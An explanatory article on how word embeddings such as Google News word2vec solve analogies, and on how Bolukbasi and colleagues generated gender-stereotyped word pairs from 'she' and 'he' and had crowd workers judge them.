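# Gender-stereotyped analogies in word embeddings: how they are generated from she and he, and what they show

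## What are word embeddings, and how do they solve analogy puzzles?

A word embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary a list of numbers, called a vector. A program learns these numbers from which words appear near each other in a large body of text. The difference between two words' vectors often matches a relation between the words, such as singular to plural or country to capital, and since 2013 researchers have used such differences to solve analogy puzzles by arithmetic. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, applied this method to gender. They took the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he" and searched a vocabulary for other pairs of words whose vectors differ in the same direction. The search returned queen and king, and sister and brother, but also sewing and carpentry, and nurse and surgeon.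 Researchers disagree about what such pairs show, and much of the disagreement is about details of the arithmetic.

### Words as vectors

Embeddings rest on an observation that linguists made in the 1950s: words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar surroundings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, illustrate it with the word "ongchoi". Someone who has never met the word, but reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic, that it is superb over rice and that its leaves go with salty sauces, will guess that it is a leafy green, because "spinach" and "chard" turn up in the same surroundings. (It is water spinach.)

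A program can get the same information by counting. For each word, it records how often every other word occurs within, say, four places to the left or right. In a collection of Wikipedia text, "pie" occurs near "cherry" 442 times, "data" 8 times and "computer" twice. For "digital" the three counts are 5, 1,683 and 1,670, and for "information" they are 5, 3,982 and 3,325. Each word's counts form a vector, and the vectors for "digital" and "information" are much more like each other than like the one for "cherry".

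The usual way to put a number on that impression is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(\vec{v},\vec{w}) = \frac{\vec{v}\cdot\vec{w}}{\|\vec{v}\|\,\|\vec{w}\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. With the three counts above, the cosine is 0.996 for "digital" and "information" and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information".

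Without this division, common words would look similar to everything, because they have larger counts, and therefore longer vectors, than rare ones. Most work on analogies divides each vector by its own length at the start, so that every vector has length 1 and words differ only in direction. The cosine of two words is then their dot product, and the square of the straight-line distance between them is 2 − 2 cos, so words are closer together when their directions are more similar.

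### How word2vec learns its vectors

Vectors of raw counts are unwieldy because they have as many entries as the vocabulary has words, and most of the entries are zero. Word2vec, a program that a team at Google released in 2013, produces vectors of a few hundred numbers by prediction instead of counting. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) describes its two versions. The continuous bag-of-words version (CBOW) predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors, while the skip-gram version predicts the neighbours from the word.

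Predicting a word outright would mean computing a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, which may run to millions. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced that with an easier task called negative sampling, in which the program only has to tell real neighbours from a few words drawn at random. Jurafsky and Martin walk through the skip-gram case with the phrase "a tablespoon of apricot jam". The program starts by giving every word two random vectors, one for when the word is the target and one for when it is somebody else's neighbour. It then takes the target "apricot", the real neighbour "jam", and two random words, say "matrix" and "Tolstoy". It computes the probability that a word with neighbour vector $\vec{c}$ really occurs near the target $\vec{w}$ as

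$$\sigma(\vec{c}\cdot\vec{w}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\vec{c}\cdot\vec{w}}}$$

which is near 1 when the dot product is large and near 0 when it is very negative. Finally it nudges all the vectors involved so as to increase

$$\log\sigma(\vec{c}_{\text{jam}}\cdot\vec{w}) + \log\sigma(-\vec{c}_{\text{matrix}}\cdot\vec{w}) + \log\sigma(-\vec{c}_{\text{Tolstoy}}\cdot\vec{w})$$

In effect, "apricot" moves a little towards "jam" and a little away from the other two. The program then repeats the process for each remaining word in the collection. Nobody has to label anything by hand, because the text shows which neighbours are real. When training ends, the program discards the predictions and keeps the target vectors as the word embeddings.

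This procedure places words that are used in similar ways close together. "Apricot" and "peach" both occur near "jam", "ripe" and "tart", so training moves their vectors towards the same neighbour vectors, and so towards each other, even if the two words never appear in the same sentence. In the demonstration program that comes with Google's *word2vec*, the closest words to "france" are "spain" (cosine 0.68), "belgium" (0.67) and "netherlands" (0.65). This closeness comes from how the words are used, not from their dictionary definitions. Word2vec also learns a single vector per word, however many senses the word has, so "man" has the same vector whether it means an adult male or humankind, or is used as an exclamation or a verb.

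### The Google News embedding

Few researchers train word2vec from scratch, because Google published a set of vectors that anyone can download. Most of the results on gendered analogies use these vectors. Google trained them on about 100 billion words of news text, and the set covers 3 million words and phrases, each with a vector of 300 numbers. The individual numbers have no clear interpretation, and no single one stands for gender or royalty.

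A program finds the phrases by scanning the text before training. It joins two words into a single entry when they occur side by side far more often than expected from their separate frequencies, and repeated passes build longer phrases. "New York Times" and "computer programmer" each become one entry with its own vector, while "this is" stays two words.

The 2013 papers do not spell out how Google trained the vectors, but the Cultural Cartography website, which documents them, quotes Mikolov as saying that the run used the continuous bag-of-words version rather than skip-gram, with three random words for each real one, and took about nine hours. The command line that Mikolov posted sets a window of five words. Both versions pull words with shared neighbours together in the same way.

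Bolukbasi and colleagues chose this embedding because it was public, high-quality and easy to build into other software. They add that one might have hoped it would contain little gender bias, because professional journalists wrote much of the text it was trained on.

### Man is to king as woman is to what?

Researchers discovered that vectors can solve analogies slightly before word2vec appeared. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) studied vectors from a recurrent neural network, an earlier kind of language model that processes text one word at a time. They noticed that the difference between "apple" and "apples" was roughly the same as the difference between "car" and "cars", and that something similar held for relations of meaning. Starting from "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" led to a point very close to "queen".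 Why differences between vectors capture such relations is a question about the text the vectors come from, but the same arithmetic can be applied to any three-word query, a puzzle in which three words are given and the fourth must be found.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, gave the recipe the name it now goes by, 3CosAdd. For "man is to king as woman is to ?" it returns

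$$x^{*} = \underset{x}{\arg\max}\ \cos\left(\vec{x},\ \overrightarrow{\text{king}} - \overrightarrow{\text{man}} + \overrightarrow{\text{woman}}\right)$$

that is, the word x whose vector has the highest cosine with king − man + woman. In the Google News embedding the calculation runs as follows:

1. Subtract the 300 numbers for "man" from the 300 numbers for "king". The result is the step that leads from "man" to "king".
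2. Add the 300 numbers for "woman", which means taking the same step from a different starting point. The sum is a location in the space, and in general no word sits exactly there.
3. Compute the cosine between that location and every word in the vocabulary, and return the word with the highest.

In *Word2Vec*, Church (2016) ran this query on the Google News vectors and listed the ten best candidates. Here are the first three and the sixth, with each candidate's similarity to the three query words.

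| Candidate | Similarity to "king" | Similarity to "woman" | Similarity to "man" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| queen | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| monarch | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| princess | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| kings | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.52 |

The three middle columns are enough to reproduce the ranking. Levy and Goldberg showed that, when all word vectors have length 1, 3CosAdd picks the same word as the sum

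$$\cos(\vec{x},\overrightarrow{\text{king}}) - \cos(\vec{x},\overrightarrow{\text{man}}) + \cos(\vec{x},\overrightarrow{\text{woman}})$$

For "queen" this comes to 0.65 − 0.17 + 0.32 = 0.80, for "monarch" to 0.70, for "princess" to 0.67 and for "kings" to 0.59. The scores in the last column are lower only because the cosine also divides by the length of king − man + woman, about 1.13, which is the same for every candidate. The method therefore favors words that are similar to "king" and "woman" but not to "man". "Kings" is more similar to "king" than "queen" is, but it ranks sixth because it has almost no similarity to "woman".

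Church counts only two of the ten candidates, "queen" and "princess", as both feminine and singular, as the puzzle requires. The count should probably be three, since the table marks "Queen Consort" as masculine. The other candidates include "crown prince", "prince" and "sultan".

How often the recipe finds the right word depends heavily on the relation. Mikolov and colleagues at Google built a test of 19,544 questions covering fourteen relations, in which only the exact expected word counts as correct. Church found that the Google News vectors got 91% of its comparatives right ("young" to "younger") and 85% of its family words ("uncle" to "aunt"), but only 29% of its questions that turn an adjective into an adverb. On 190 puzzles that Church adapted from the SAT, the American college admission test, accuracy was 1%. Even the high scores call for some caution, because every word in the Google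 test appears in at least two positions, which leaves very few possible answers. Church exploited this to write a "cheating" solver that scored 98.7%. Still, male and female family terms are among the relations that the recipe handles well.

The answer to a three-word query also may not be one of the three words supplied. For the query above, the program skips "man", "king" and "woman" in step 3, however close they are to the target. Mikolov and colleagues state this rule in the paper that introduced word2vec, and most studies follow it, according to *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016). The rule is easy to overlook, but it can determine which word the program returns for queries about gender and occupations.

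Levy and Goldberg also proposed a multiplicative variant, 3CosMul, which first rescales every cosine c to (c + 1)/2, so that none is negative, and then returns the word x with the highest value of

$$\frac{\cos(\vec{x},\overrightarrow{\text{king}})\,\cos(\vec{x},\overrightarrow{\text{woman}})}{\cos(\vec{x},\overrightarrow{\text{man}}) + 0.001}$$

Multiplying the similarities keeps one large similarity from outweighing the others. It raised accuracy on the Google test from 62.7% to 66.7% for vectors that Levy and Goldberg trained on Wikipedia.

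### From queens to homemakers

For the first few years, researchers used three-word queries mostly to show how good embeddings were. Bolukbasi and colleagues put them to a different use. In the Google News embedding, they reported,

$$\overrightarrow{\text{man}} - \overrightarrow{\text{woman}} \approx \overrightarrow{\text{computer programmer}} - \overrightarrow{\text{homemaker}}$$

so that the query "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ?" comes back with "homemaker". Another query, "father is to doctor as mother is to ?", comes back with "nurse". The arithmetic is the same as for king and queen, and only the words supplied have changed. The first of these queries gave the paper its title and made the subject famous. But someone has to think of "computer programmer" before a three-word query can return "homemaker", and the paper also introduced a different method, which takes only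 two words, such as "she" and "he", and finds both halves of each new pair by itself.

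## How does the method generate word pairs from she and he?

The second method of Bolukbasi and colleagues generates word pairs from a seed pair, "she" and "he", which fixes the relation. It searches for words x and y that make "she is to x as he is to y" a good analogy. The researchers preferred these pronouns to "woman" and "man" because the pronouns are frequent and have fewer other senses.

The experimenter doesn't have to supply x or y, so fewer of their expectations go into the search. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, count this as an advantage, although they are otherwise critical of using analogies to detect bias. They point out that people who ask "man is to doctor as woman is to ?" often expect a biased answer.

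The idea of generating analogies, rather than solving them, is older than word2vec. *Learning Analogies and Semantic Relations*, from 2003, describes a program that took one word pair and ranked 369 ready-made pairs by how similar their relation was to the first pair's. It also measured similarity with a cosine, but it needed 128 queries to the AltaVista search engine to describe each pair, and the experiments used 287,232 queries in all. In an embedding, one subtraction describes the relation between two words, so a program can try every pair in the vocabulary.

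### The steps in order

The procedure for the Google News embedding runs as follows.

1. Take the 50,000 most frequent entries. Discard every entry that contains an upper-case letter, a digit or a punctuation mark, and every entry of 20 characters or more. This leaves 26,377 words and phrases.
2. Divide each word's vector by its own length, so that every vector has length 1.
3. Subtract the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and scale the result to length 1. This is the seed direction.
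4. Give every pair of words (x, y) a score. If x and y are further apart than a fixed limit, the distance threshold δ, the score is 0. For all other pairs it is

$$S(x,y)=\cos(\vec{x}-\vec{y},\ \overrightarrow{\text{she}}-\overrightarrow{\text{he}})$$

5. Sort the pairs from the highest score to the lowest.
6. Go down the sorted list and skip any pair whose x has already appeared. Stop when the list is long enough. The authors stopped at 150 pairs.

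The score is high when the step from y to x runs in nearly the same direction as the step from "he" to "she". All the paper's experiments use δ = 1.

A vocabulary of 26,377 entries contains 26,377 × 26,376 / 2 pairs, or about 348 million. The program needs to consider each pair in only one order, because swapping x and y reverses the difference between them, which changes only the sign of the score. If nurse and surgeon score 0.4, then surgeon and nurse score −0.4. The program keeps only positive scores, so the word that leans more toward "she" always comes first. The seed pair, "she" and "he", scores exactly 1 because its difference is parallel to itself, and it appears in the published list.

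The filter in step 1 limits which pairs the method can generate. According to Nissim and colleagues, "computer programmer" is the 57,255th most frequent entry, so it falls outside the first 50,000. The pair generator therefore could not have produced the analogy in the title of the 2016 paper. That analogy came from a three-word query solved with 3CosAdd. When Ellis, Polanco and colleagues reran the pair generator for *Replicating 'Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemakers?'*, a student project at Carleton College, it matched "homemaker" with "schoolteacher". That pair ranked 774th, below the 150 that Bolukbasi and colleagues published.

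The ban on upper-case letters should also exclude nearly all names of people, companies and places, but the published list includes Mary and John. Both names are in the ten word pairs that the authors use elsewhere in the paper to define gender. They may have put those words back into the vocabulary after filtering, but the paper does not say so.

### What the score measures

The formula becomes easier to read after a little algebra. Write $\vec{d}$ for the seed direction. The dot product of a word's vector with $\vec{d}$ is the word's projection, which tells how far the vector reaches along the seed direction. A positive projection means that the word is more similar to "she" than to "he", a negative one means the opposite, and zero means that it is equally similar to both. Because $\vec{d}$ has length 1,

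$$\cos(\vec{d},\ \vec{x}-\vec{y})=\frac{\vec{d}\cdot(\vec{x}-\vec{y})}{\|\vec{x}-\vec{y}\|}=\frac{\text{projection of }x-\text{projection of }y}{\text{distance between }x\text{ and }y}$$

The numerator is the gap between the two projections, or how much more x leans toward "she" than y does. The denominator is how different the two words are overall. A pair can score high because its words differ greatly in how far they lean toward "she", or because they are so similar in other respects that even a modest gap makes up much of the difference between them.

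The course notes *Word Bias* give the projections in the Google News embedding for five pairs that the method returned. The last column below is the first projection minus the second.

| x | Projection of x | y | Projection of y | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.333 | surgeon | −0.048 | 0.381 |
| cosmetics | 0.331 | pharmaceuticals | −0.011 | 0.342 |
| sewing | 0.302 | carpentry | −0.028 | 0.330 |
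| softball | 0.260 | baseball | −0.066 | 0.326 |
| vocalist | 0.140 | guitarist | −0.041 | 0.181 |

In all five pairs, the first word accounts for more than three-quarters of the gap. "Cosmetics" leans strongly to "she", while "pharmaceuticals" is close to neutral. For comparison, "maestro", which Bolukbasi and colleagues list as the most he-leaning occupation, has a projection of −0.203 in the same notes. The pair therefore mainly reflects a link between cosmetics and women, though a reader who sees "she is to cosmetics as he is to pharmaceuticals" will probably think the embedding links pharmaceuticals with men.

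The word y need not lean toward "he", because only the difference between the two words matters. For example, the published list pairs "female" with "male", although Bolukbasi and colleagues report that both words lean toward the female side, "female" further than "male". (They measured this along a direction that combines all ten of their gender pairs, not just "she" and "he".) They guess that this is due to phrases such as "male nurse", which put "male" in contexts where "female" words are common. The list also pairs "male counterparts", on the she side, with "counterparts", presumably because journalists write about someone's male counterparts mainly when that person is a woman.

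By Pythagoras, the squared score is the share of the squared distance between x and y that lies along the seed direction. The rest is unrelated to the difference between "she" and "he". A score of 0.37, for instance, leaves 86% of the squared distance in perpendicular directions. That score is still far from chance, since two random directions in 300 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.06 of zero. But it corresponds to an angle of 68 degrees, so such a pair is only loosely parallel to "she" and "he".

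The scaling in step 3 doesn't affect the scores, because a cosine ignores the lengths of the vectors it compares. The program would get the same scores from the raw difference between "she" and "he". The scaling in step 2 does affect them, because it changes the word vectors before they are subtracted. For example, if two word vectors point in exactly the same direction but one is three times as long as the other, their difference after scaling is zero. Without scaling, the difference is a long vector, which the program would treat as a relation and compare with the one between "he" and "she". The direction in the course notes comes from the unscaled vectors for "she" and "he", so the projections there may differ a little from those that Bolukbasi and colleagues used.

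### Why the two words must be close

Every word vector has length 1, so the distance threshold δ = 1 means that two words can form a pair only if they are at least as close to each other as they are to the origin. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. For this to be at most 1, cos θ must be at least 0.5, so the angle can be at most 60 degrees.

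The similarities that Church listed for the king and queen puzzle show how strict the distance threshold is. "Queen" and "king" have a cosine of 0.65, which puts them 0.84 apart, so they pass easily. "Princess" and "king", at 0.52, are 0.98 apart and only just pass. "Queen" and "woman", at 0.32, are 1.17 apart, so the pair generator scores them zero. Two random vectors in 300 dimensions are close to perpendicular, or about 1.41 apart. The threshold therefore rules out pairs of unrelated words, along with many pairs that people would call related.

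The score of an admitted pair is also never smaller than its gap, because the program divides the gap by a number no greater than 1. The projections in the table give nurse and surgeon a gap of about 0.38, so their score must be at least that.

"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" gives no theoretical reason for setting δ to 1 and reports only that it often works well in practice. With a smaller δ the program returns near-synonyms, and with a larger one it returns pairs whose connection is vaguer and more "creative".

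### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a word x has a projection of 0.20, so it leans moderately toward "she". There are three candidates for its partner y. All the figures are made up to keep the arithmetic short.

| Candidate y | Projection of y | Distance from x | Gap ÷ distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a related word that leans to "he" | −0.15 | 0.95 | 0.35 ÷ 0.95 = 0.37 | allowed |
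| a distant word that leans strongly to "he" | −0.40 | 1.25 | 0.60 ÷ 1.25 = 0.48 | cut by δ, score 0 |
| a near-synonym that leans slightly to "she" | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.15 ÷ 0.40 = 0.375 | allowed |

The distant word would have by far the highest score if there were no threshold. But it is 1.25 away from x, a cosine of only 0.22, so the program discards it. Of the remaining two, the near-synonym scores slightly higher (0.375 against 0.368). Its gap is less than half as large as the related word's, but the program divides it by a much smaller distance. Since each x may appear only once, the final list pairs x with its near-synonym and not with the word that leans to "he".

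A reader of that list could easily misjudge the pair, because the form "she is to x as he is to y" suggests that y is associated with men, although y is slightly closer to "she". The rank of a pair does not show whether y is closer to "he" or to "she". Readers can find out only by looking up the two projections separately, and the published list of pairs does not include them.

### Two scores that the authors rejected

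Bolukbasi and colleagues explain in an appendix why they did not use a simpler score. The obvious candidate is the parallelogram distance,

$$\left\|(\overrightarrow{\text{she}}-\overrightarrow{\text{he}})-(\vec{x}-\vec{y})\right\|$$

which is zero when the four words are the corners of a perfect parallelogram. It asks for more than the cosine does, because the two differences must match in length as well as in direction. It is also the natural extension of the usual way to solve a three-word query. If "she", "he" and x are given, the expression is the distance from y to the point $\vec{t} = \vec{x}-\overrightarrow{\text{she}}+\overrightarrow{\text{he}}$, and for vectors of length 1 its square is

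$$\|\vec{y}-\vec{t}\|^2 = 1+\|\vec{t}\|^2-2\,\vec{y}\cdot\vec{t}$$

Only the last term depends on y, so the word with the smallest distance also has the highest cosine to $\vec{t}$, and 3CosAdd picks that word.

The parallelogram distance favors pairs of words that hardly differ. For many words x, the closest word to $\vec{t}$ is x itself. The exclusion rule bars x as an answer, but the next-closest word is often very similar to x. In most of these cases, according to the paper, the method also produces the opposite analogy. It might return both "she is to seventh as he is to sixth" and "she is to sixth as he is to seventh", which cannot both be good analogies. The cosine score prevents this because reversing a pair changes the sign of its score.

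The invented example shows how parallelogram distance can rank a pair of very close words above a pair with a larger gender difference. If "she" and "he" are 0.8 apart, the squared parallelogram distance of a pair is 0.8² plus the squared distance between x and y, minus 2 × 0.8 × the gap between their projections. For x and the related word that leans to "he", this is 0.64 + 0.90 − 0.56 = 0.98. For x and a word only 0.20 away, with a projection of 0.19 and therefore a gap of 0.01, it is 0.64 + 0.04 − 0.016, or about 0.66. Smaller is better, so the very close pair ranks well above the other. The cosine score reverses the order, with 0.37 for the related word and 0.05 for the very close one.

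The authors compared the two scores on the real embedding. They took each method's first 100 pairs that contained no gender-specific words and showed the first ten from each list that were missing from the other. The columns here are in alphabetical order.

| Parallelogram distance | Cosine with δ = 1 |
|---|---|
| breast cancer, cancer | bitch, bastard |
| east, west | bra, pants |
| eight, seven | cupcakes, pizzas |
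| meter hurdles, meter dash | feminine, manly |
| petite, diminutive | glamorous, flashy |
| seventh, sixth | interior designer, architect |
| seventh inning, eighth inning | nurse, surgeon |
| thousands, tens | petite, lanky |
| tripled, doubled | registered nurse, physician |
| unemployment rate, jobless rate | volleyball, football |

The paper remarks that most of the pairs on the left seem to have little connection to gender. That is a fair reading, and the algebra explains it. But the comparison leaves out the pairs that both lists share, which makes the two methods look as different as possible, and the paper does not report how many pairs were left out. The choice of score is also somewhat circular, since the aim was to find pairs that reflect gender and the score was chosen because it returned more of them. That is sensible for a search tool, but it means the resulting list is not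 a neutral sample of what the embedding contains.

The other simple option is to keep the cosine and drop the threshold. Levy and Goldberg had already found that this score, called PairDirection, solved three-word queries less well than 3CosAdd because it doesn't account for how far apart the words are. It works much worse for generating pairs. When Bolukbasi and colleagues fixed a word x on the "he" side and looked for the best partner on the "she" side, they got "her" for the vast majority of words.

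The fraction shows why. Most words in the vocabulary have nothing to do with x and are all roughly 1.4 away from it, so the bottom of the fraction is almost the same for all of them. The winner is then whichever word has the most extreme projection, whatever x may be, and "her" is about as feminine as a word can get. The threshold removes "her" from the running for nearly every x and leaves only words that have something in common with it. As the authors put it, people find it easier to compare similar things than very different ones. (The sentence in the appendix actually asks for words that are "not semantically similar", which must be a slip, since a small distance means that the words are similar.)

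They also considered 3CosMul, Levy and Goldberg's multiplicative rule. It suits queries that supply three words, but it treats x and y differently, and finding both at once requires a score that treats them alike. In an earlier paper, the authors mention that they tried a variant of it for generating pairs and found that their own score worked best, but they give no figures.

### Repeated words, and other versions of the algorithm

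That earlier paper is *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), which the same five authors presented at a workshop in June 2016. It uses the same score as the main paper, already written as a gap in projections divided by a distance, and δ is again 1. Its seed pair is "he" and "she", in that order, so it lists "surgeon, nurse" where the main paper has "nurse, surgeon". Reversing both pairs doesn't change any of the scores.

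Two other differences have more effect. The workshop vocabulary included capitalized entries, which added the names of brands and people. The 1,000 generated pairs include Hummer and minivan, Home Depot and JC Penney, and Jon and Heidi, all of which the main paper's filter would have excluded. The authors also applied a stricter rule about repeats, keeping only one pair when several shared a word on either side, whereas the main paper mentions only repeats of x.

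Under the main paper's rule, a word like "himself" can be paired with any number of she-leaning words, as long as each of those words appears only once, whereas the workshop rule gives it a single partner. The workshop rule can also keep a word from being paired with its best match if a pair higher on the list has already used that match.

The program may not have followed the main paper's description exactly. No word appears twice on the "he" side of the published list either, which would be a surprising coincidence if the program had checked only x for repeats. The replication by Ellis and colleagues also suggests a difference. They in effect followed the rule as the main paper states it, finding the single best y for every x and then ranking the results. Midwife and doctor came 154th in their ranking, yet the pair is on the published list of 150. Removing repeats on the "he" side as well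 would move such pairs up a few places.

The authors' released code, *Debiaswe*, comes with a short guide that covers finding gender-specific words and debiasing an embedding, but not generating pairs. The guide describes the repository as only partial. Responsibly, a Python package that builds on this code, has a complete pair generator. It uses each word at most once on each side, in agreement with the workshop paper. A word may still occur once as x and once as y. In the published list, for example, "blond" is y in the pair "blonde/blond" and x in "blond/burly".

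| | Workshop paper | Main paper | Responsibly (default settings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | includes capitalized words and names | 26,377 lower-case entries | first 30,000 entries |
| Distance between x and y | at most 1 | at most 1 | below 1, but not 0 |
| Repeated words | once on each side | once as x | once on each side |
| Pairs returned | 1,000 | 150 | 100 |

The package makes the search manageable by first computing the distances between all words, then throwing out the pairs that are too far apart and calculating the cosine only for the rest.

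The ban on repeats can change which partner a word gets. Nissim and colleagues wrote a version of the score for the case where one word is already known, and when they supplied "he", "she" and "doctor", it returned "nurse". So "nurse" scores at least as well with "doctor" as "midwife" does. The published list still pairs "midwife" with "doctor", because "nurse" scores slightly better with "surgeon" and cannot appear twice. The list shows only one partner for each word and leaves out others that scored about as well.

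In every version, a word can never be its own partner. If x and y are the same word, their difference is zero, which has no direction to compare with the difference between "she" and "he". Responsibly drops such pairs explicitly, which is why its table entry includes "but not 0". The pair generator therefore could not return "she is to doctor as he is to doctor", however neutral "doctor" might be in an embedding. It would have to pair "doctor" with a different word or leave it out.

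According to the package's documentation, this limit may produce fake biased analogies, so the package includes an optional check. For each generated pair, the program solves two three-word queries without the exclusion rule, one that should lead from y to x and one from x to y. It marks the pair as a match only if both queries return the expected word.

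## Which pairs came out, and how did people judge them?

Bolukbasi and colleagues asked people to judge the word pairs, because whether a pair reflects a stereotype is a question about society that can't be settled by vector arithmetic. They used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Ten workers in the United States judged each of the top 150 pairs generated for "she" and "he" from the Google News embedding. According to the paper, each worker answered yes or no to whether the pair made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. They report that at least five workers called 72 of the pairs gender-appropriate, and that at least five called 29 of them stereotyped.

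Bolukbasi and colleagues base their claim more on this experiment than on the query about computer programmers. They responded to online criticism of 3CosAdd by saying that its problems were why they had designed a different algorithm and experiment.

An appendix to the paper lists the votes for each pair. Here are ten of them.

| "She" word | "He" word | Workers who called the pair appropriate | Workers who called it a stereotype |
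|---|---|---|---|
| midwife | doctor | 1 | 10 |
| sewing | carpentry | 2 | 9 |
| registered nurse | physician | 1 | 9 |
| softball | baseball | 4 | 8 |
| hairdresser | barber | 6 | 5 |
| handbag | briefcase | 8 | 3 |
| practicality | durability | 0 | 4 |
| mammogram | colonoscopy | 0 | 1 |
| wonderful | great | 0 | 1 |
| queen | king | 10 | 0 |

Sewing and carpentry are the kind of pair the researchers were looking for. Both are crafts, and neither word refers to gender by definition. Nobody supplied either word, and nine of ten workers recognized a stereotype in the pair. In the replication by Ellis and colleagues, though, the pair ranked only 100th, while "her" and "his" came first.

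### What kinds of pairs appear

About a third of the pairs that most crowd workers called stereotyped are about occupations, including nurse and surgeon, interior designer and architect, nanny and chauffeur, and housewife and shopkeeper. Three are about sports: softball and baseball, volleyball and football, and netball and rugby. Others describe people's looks or manner, such as petite and lanky, blond and burly, sassy and snappy, or feisty and mild-mannered. The rest include cupcakes and pizzas, cosmetics and pharmaceuticals, and whore and coward.

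Most of the pairs that workers called appropriate differ in gender by definition, like niece and nephew or congresswoman and congressman. Some are biological, such as ovarian cancer and prostate cancer, and three come from horse breeding and racing: filly and colt, fillies and colts, and mare and gelding. Fifteen of the appropriate relations appear in both singular and plural, but only one stereotyped relation does (vocalist and guitarist). Counting each relation once hardly changes the result, leaving 28 stereotyped pairs out of 132, or 21%.

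Workers disagreed about clothing. Nine called skirts and shorts a stereotype, but eight called handbag and briefcase appropriate, and six said the same of blouse and shirt. Six called gown and blazer appropriate, and five called it stereotyped. Elsewhere in the paper, Bolukbasi and colleagues classify all clothing words as gender-neutral, because people of every gender wear every type of clothing. By that standard, a link between blouses and women is a bias, although most workers accepted it. Conversely, workers judged five pairs stereotyped even though each contains a word that Bolukbasi and colleagues list as gender-specific: housewife, feminism, salesman, diva or witch.

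About a third of the pairs got a majority for neither answer. A few make little sense, such as "kinda" and "guy". In others, a gendered word is matched with a neutral one, as in mommy and kid, or teenage girls and youths. Some pairs of compliments also belong here, and together they form a pattern that is hard to see in any one of them:

- lovely and brilliant (four stereotype votes)
- gorgeous and magnificent (four)
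- beautiful and majestic (three)
- beauty and grandeur (two)

The "she" words are mostly about looks, and the "he" words are mostly about greatness or talent. Workers who judge one pair at a time can easily miss this pattern, so a count of stereotyped pairs may understate the stereotyping in the list.

### Five votes or six?

Bolukbasi and colleagues define a "majority" of ten workers as five or more, but their totals don't match that rule. Their appendix table has 148 rows for the original embedding, two fewer than the 150 pairs they describe. A recount gives these totals.

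| | Five or more votes | Six or more votes | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 38 | 29 | 29 |
| Appropriate | 73 | 71 | 72 |

The reported 29 is the number of pairs with at least six stereotype votes. The reported 72 appropriate pairs also fit a cutoff of six if one of the two missing pairs was judged appropriate. They can't fit a cutoff of five, because 73 of the printed pairs already meet it. The 6% reported for the embedding after hard debiasing also matches a cutoff of six. The authors evidently counted strict majorities and described the rule wrongly.

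With a cutoff of five votes, the stereotyped share rises from 19% to about 25%. The paper seems to use both cutoffs, because one of its figures gives hairdresser and barber as an example of a stereotype. That pair got exactly five stereotype votes, so it isn't one of the 29 pairs that meet the higher cutoff.

Seventeen pairs have five or six stereotype votes, and because only ten workers judged each pair, chance decides many of these cases. If exactly half of all potential workers would call a pair a stereotype, ten workers drawn at random would give it six or more votes about 38% of the time. Individual labels near the cutoff are therefore unreliable, while pairs with nine or ten votes are much safer examples.

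### The longer list in the workshop paper

In the workshop paper, Bolukbasi and colleagues had workers rate a much larger set, the top 1,000 pairs for "he" and "she", again with ten US workers per pair. They report that 21% of the judgments were "stereotypical" and 32% "nonsensical". But in the caption of their table of examples, they give 21% as the share of the 1,000 *pairs* that were rated as stereotyped.

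These are different quantities. A thousand pairs with ten workers each give 10,000 judgments, so the first version means about 2,100 individual votes. The second means about 210 pairs that passed some cutoff, which the paper doesn't state. The two quantities also differ in the main study, where 27% of the individual judgments were votes for "stereotype" but only 20% of the printed pairs got six or more such votes. The wording about judgments is probably right, because it is more specific and covers both percentages. If so, the paper doesn't give the number of stereotyped pairs.

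The longer list better shows the range of stereotypes in the embedding. All ten workers called 28 of its pairs stereotyped, but they agreed on only one pair, midwife and doctor, in the main study. The 28 include woodworking and quilting, hockey and figure skating, pilots and flight attendant, beers and cocktails, and alcoholism and eating disorders. *Sports Illustrated* and *Vanity Fair* are also among them.

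At the other extreme, 505 pairs received no stereotype votes. In the paper's random sample of twelve of these pairs, eight are names of people, such as Christopher and Jennifer. The names help explain why stereotype votes made up a smaller share of the judgments than in the main study, whose filter removed nearly all names.

Some pairs appear in both studies, which gives a rough idea of how stable the votes are. Surgeon and nurse got ten stereotype votes in the workshop study and nine in the main one, as did carpentry and sewing. Chauffeur and nanny went from ten to eight, as did architect and interior designer. The workers still agreed closely about these pairs. Some drop is to be expected, because the workshop paper lists complete votes only for pairs that got all ten or none, and a pair with ten votes can't gain any.

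### What the workers were asked

The questionnaire printed in the paper differs from the two yes/no questions described in its text. It reads, "Which analogies are stereotypes? Which ones are appropriate analogies?" Workers are then told to tick the analogies that are stereotypes and the ones that are nonsensical. The instruction to tick nonsensical analogies appears twice, and one was probably meant to be for appropriate analogies.

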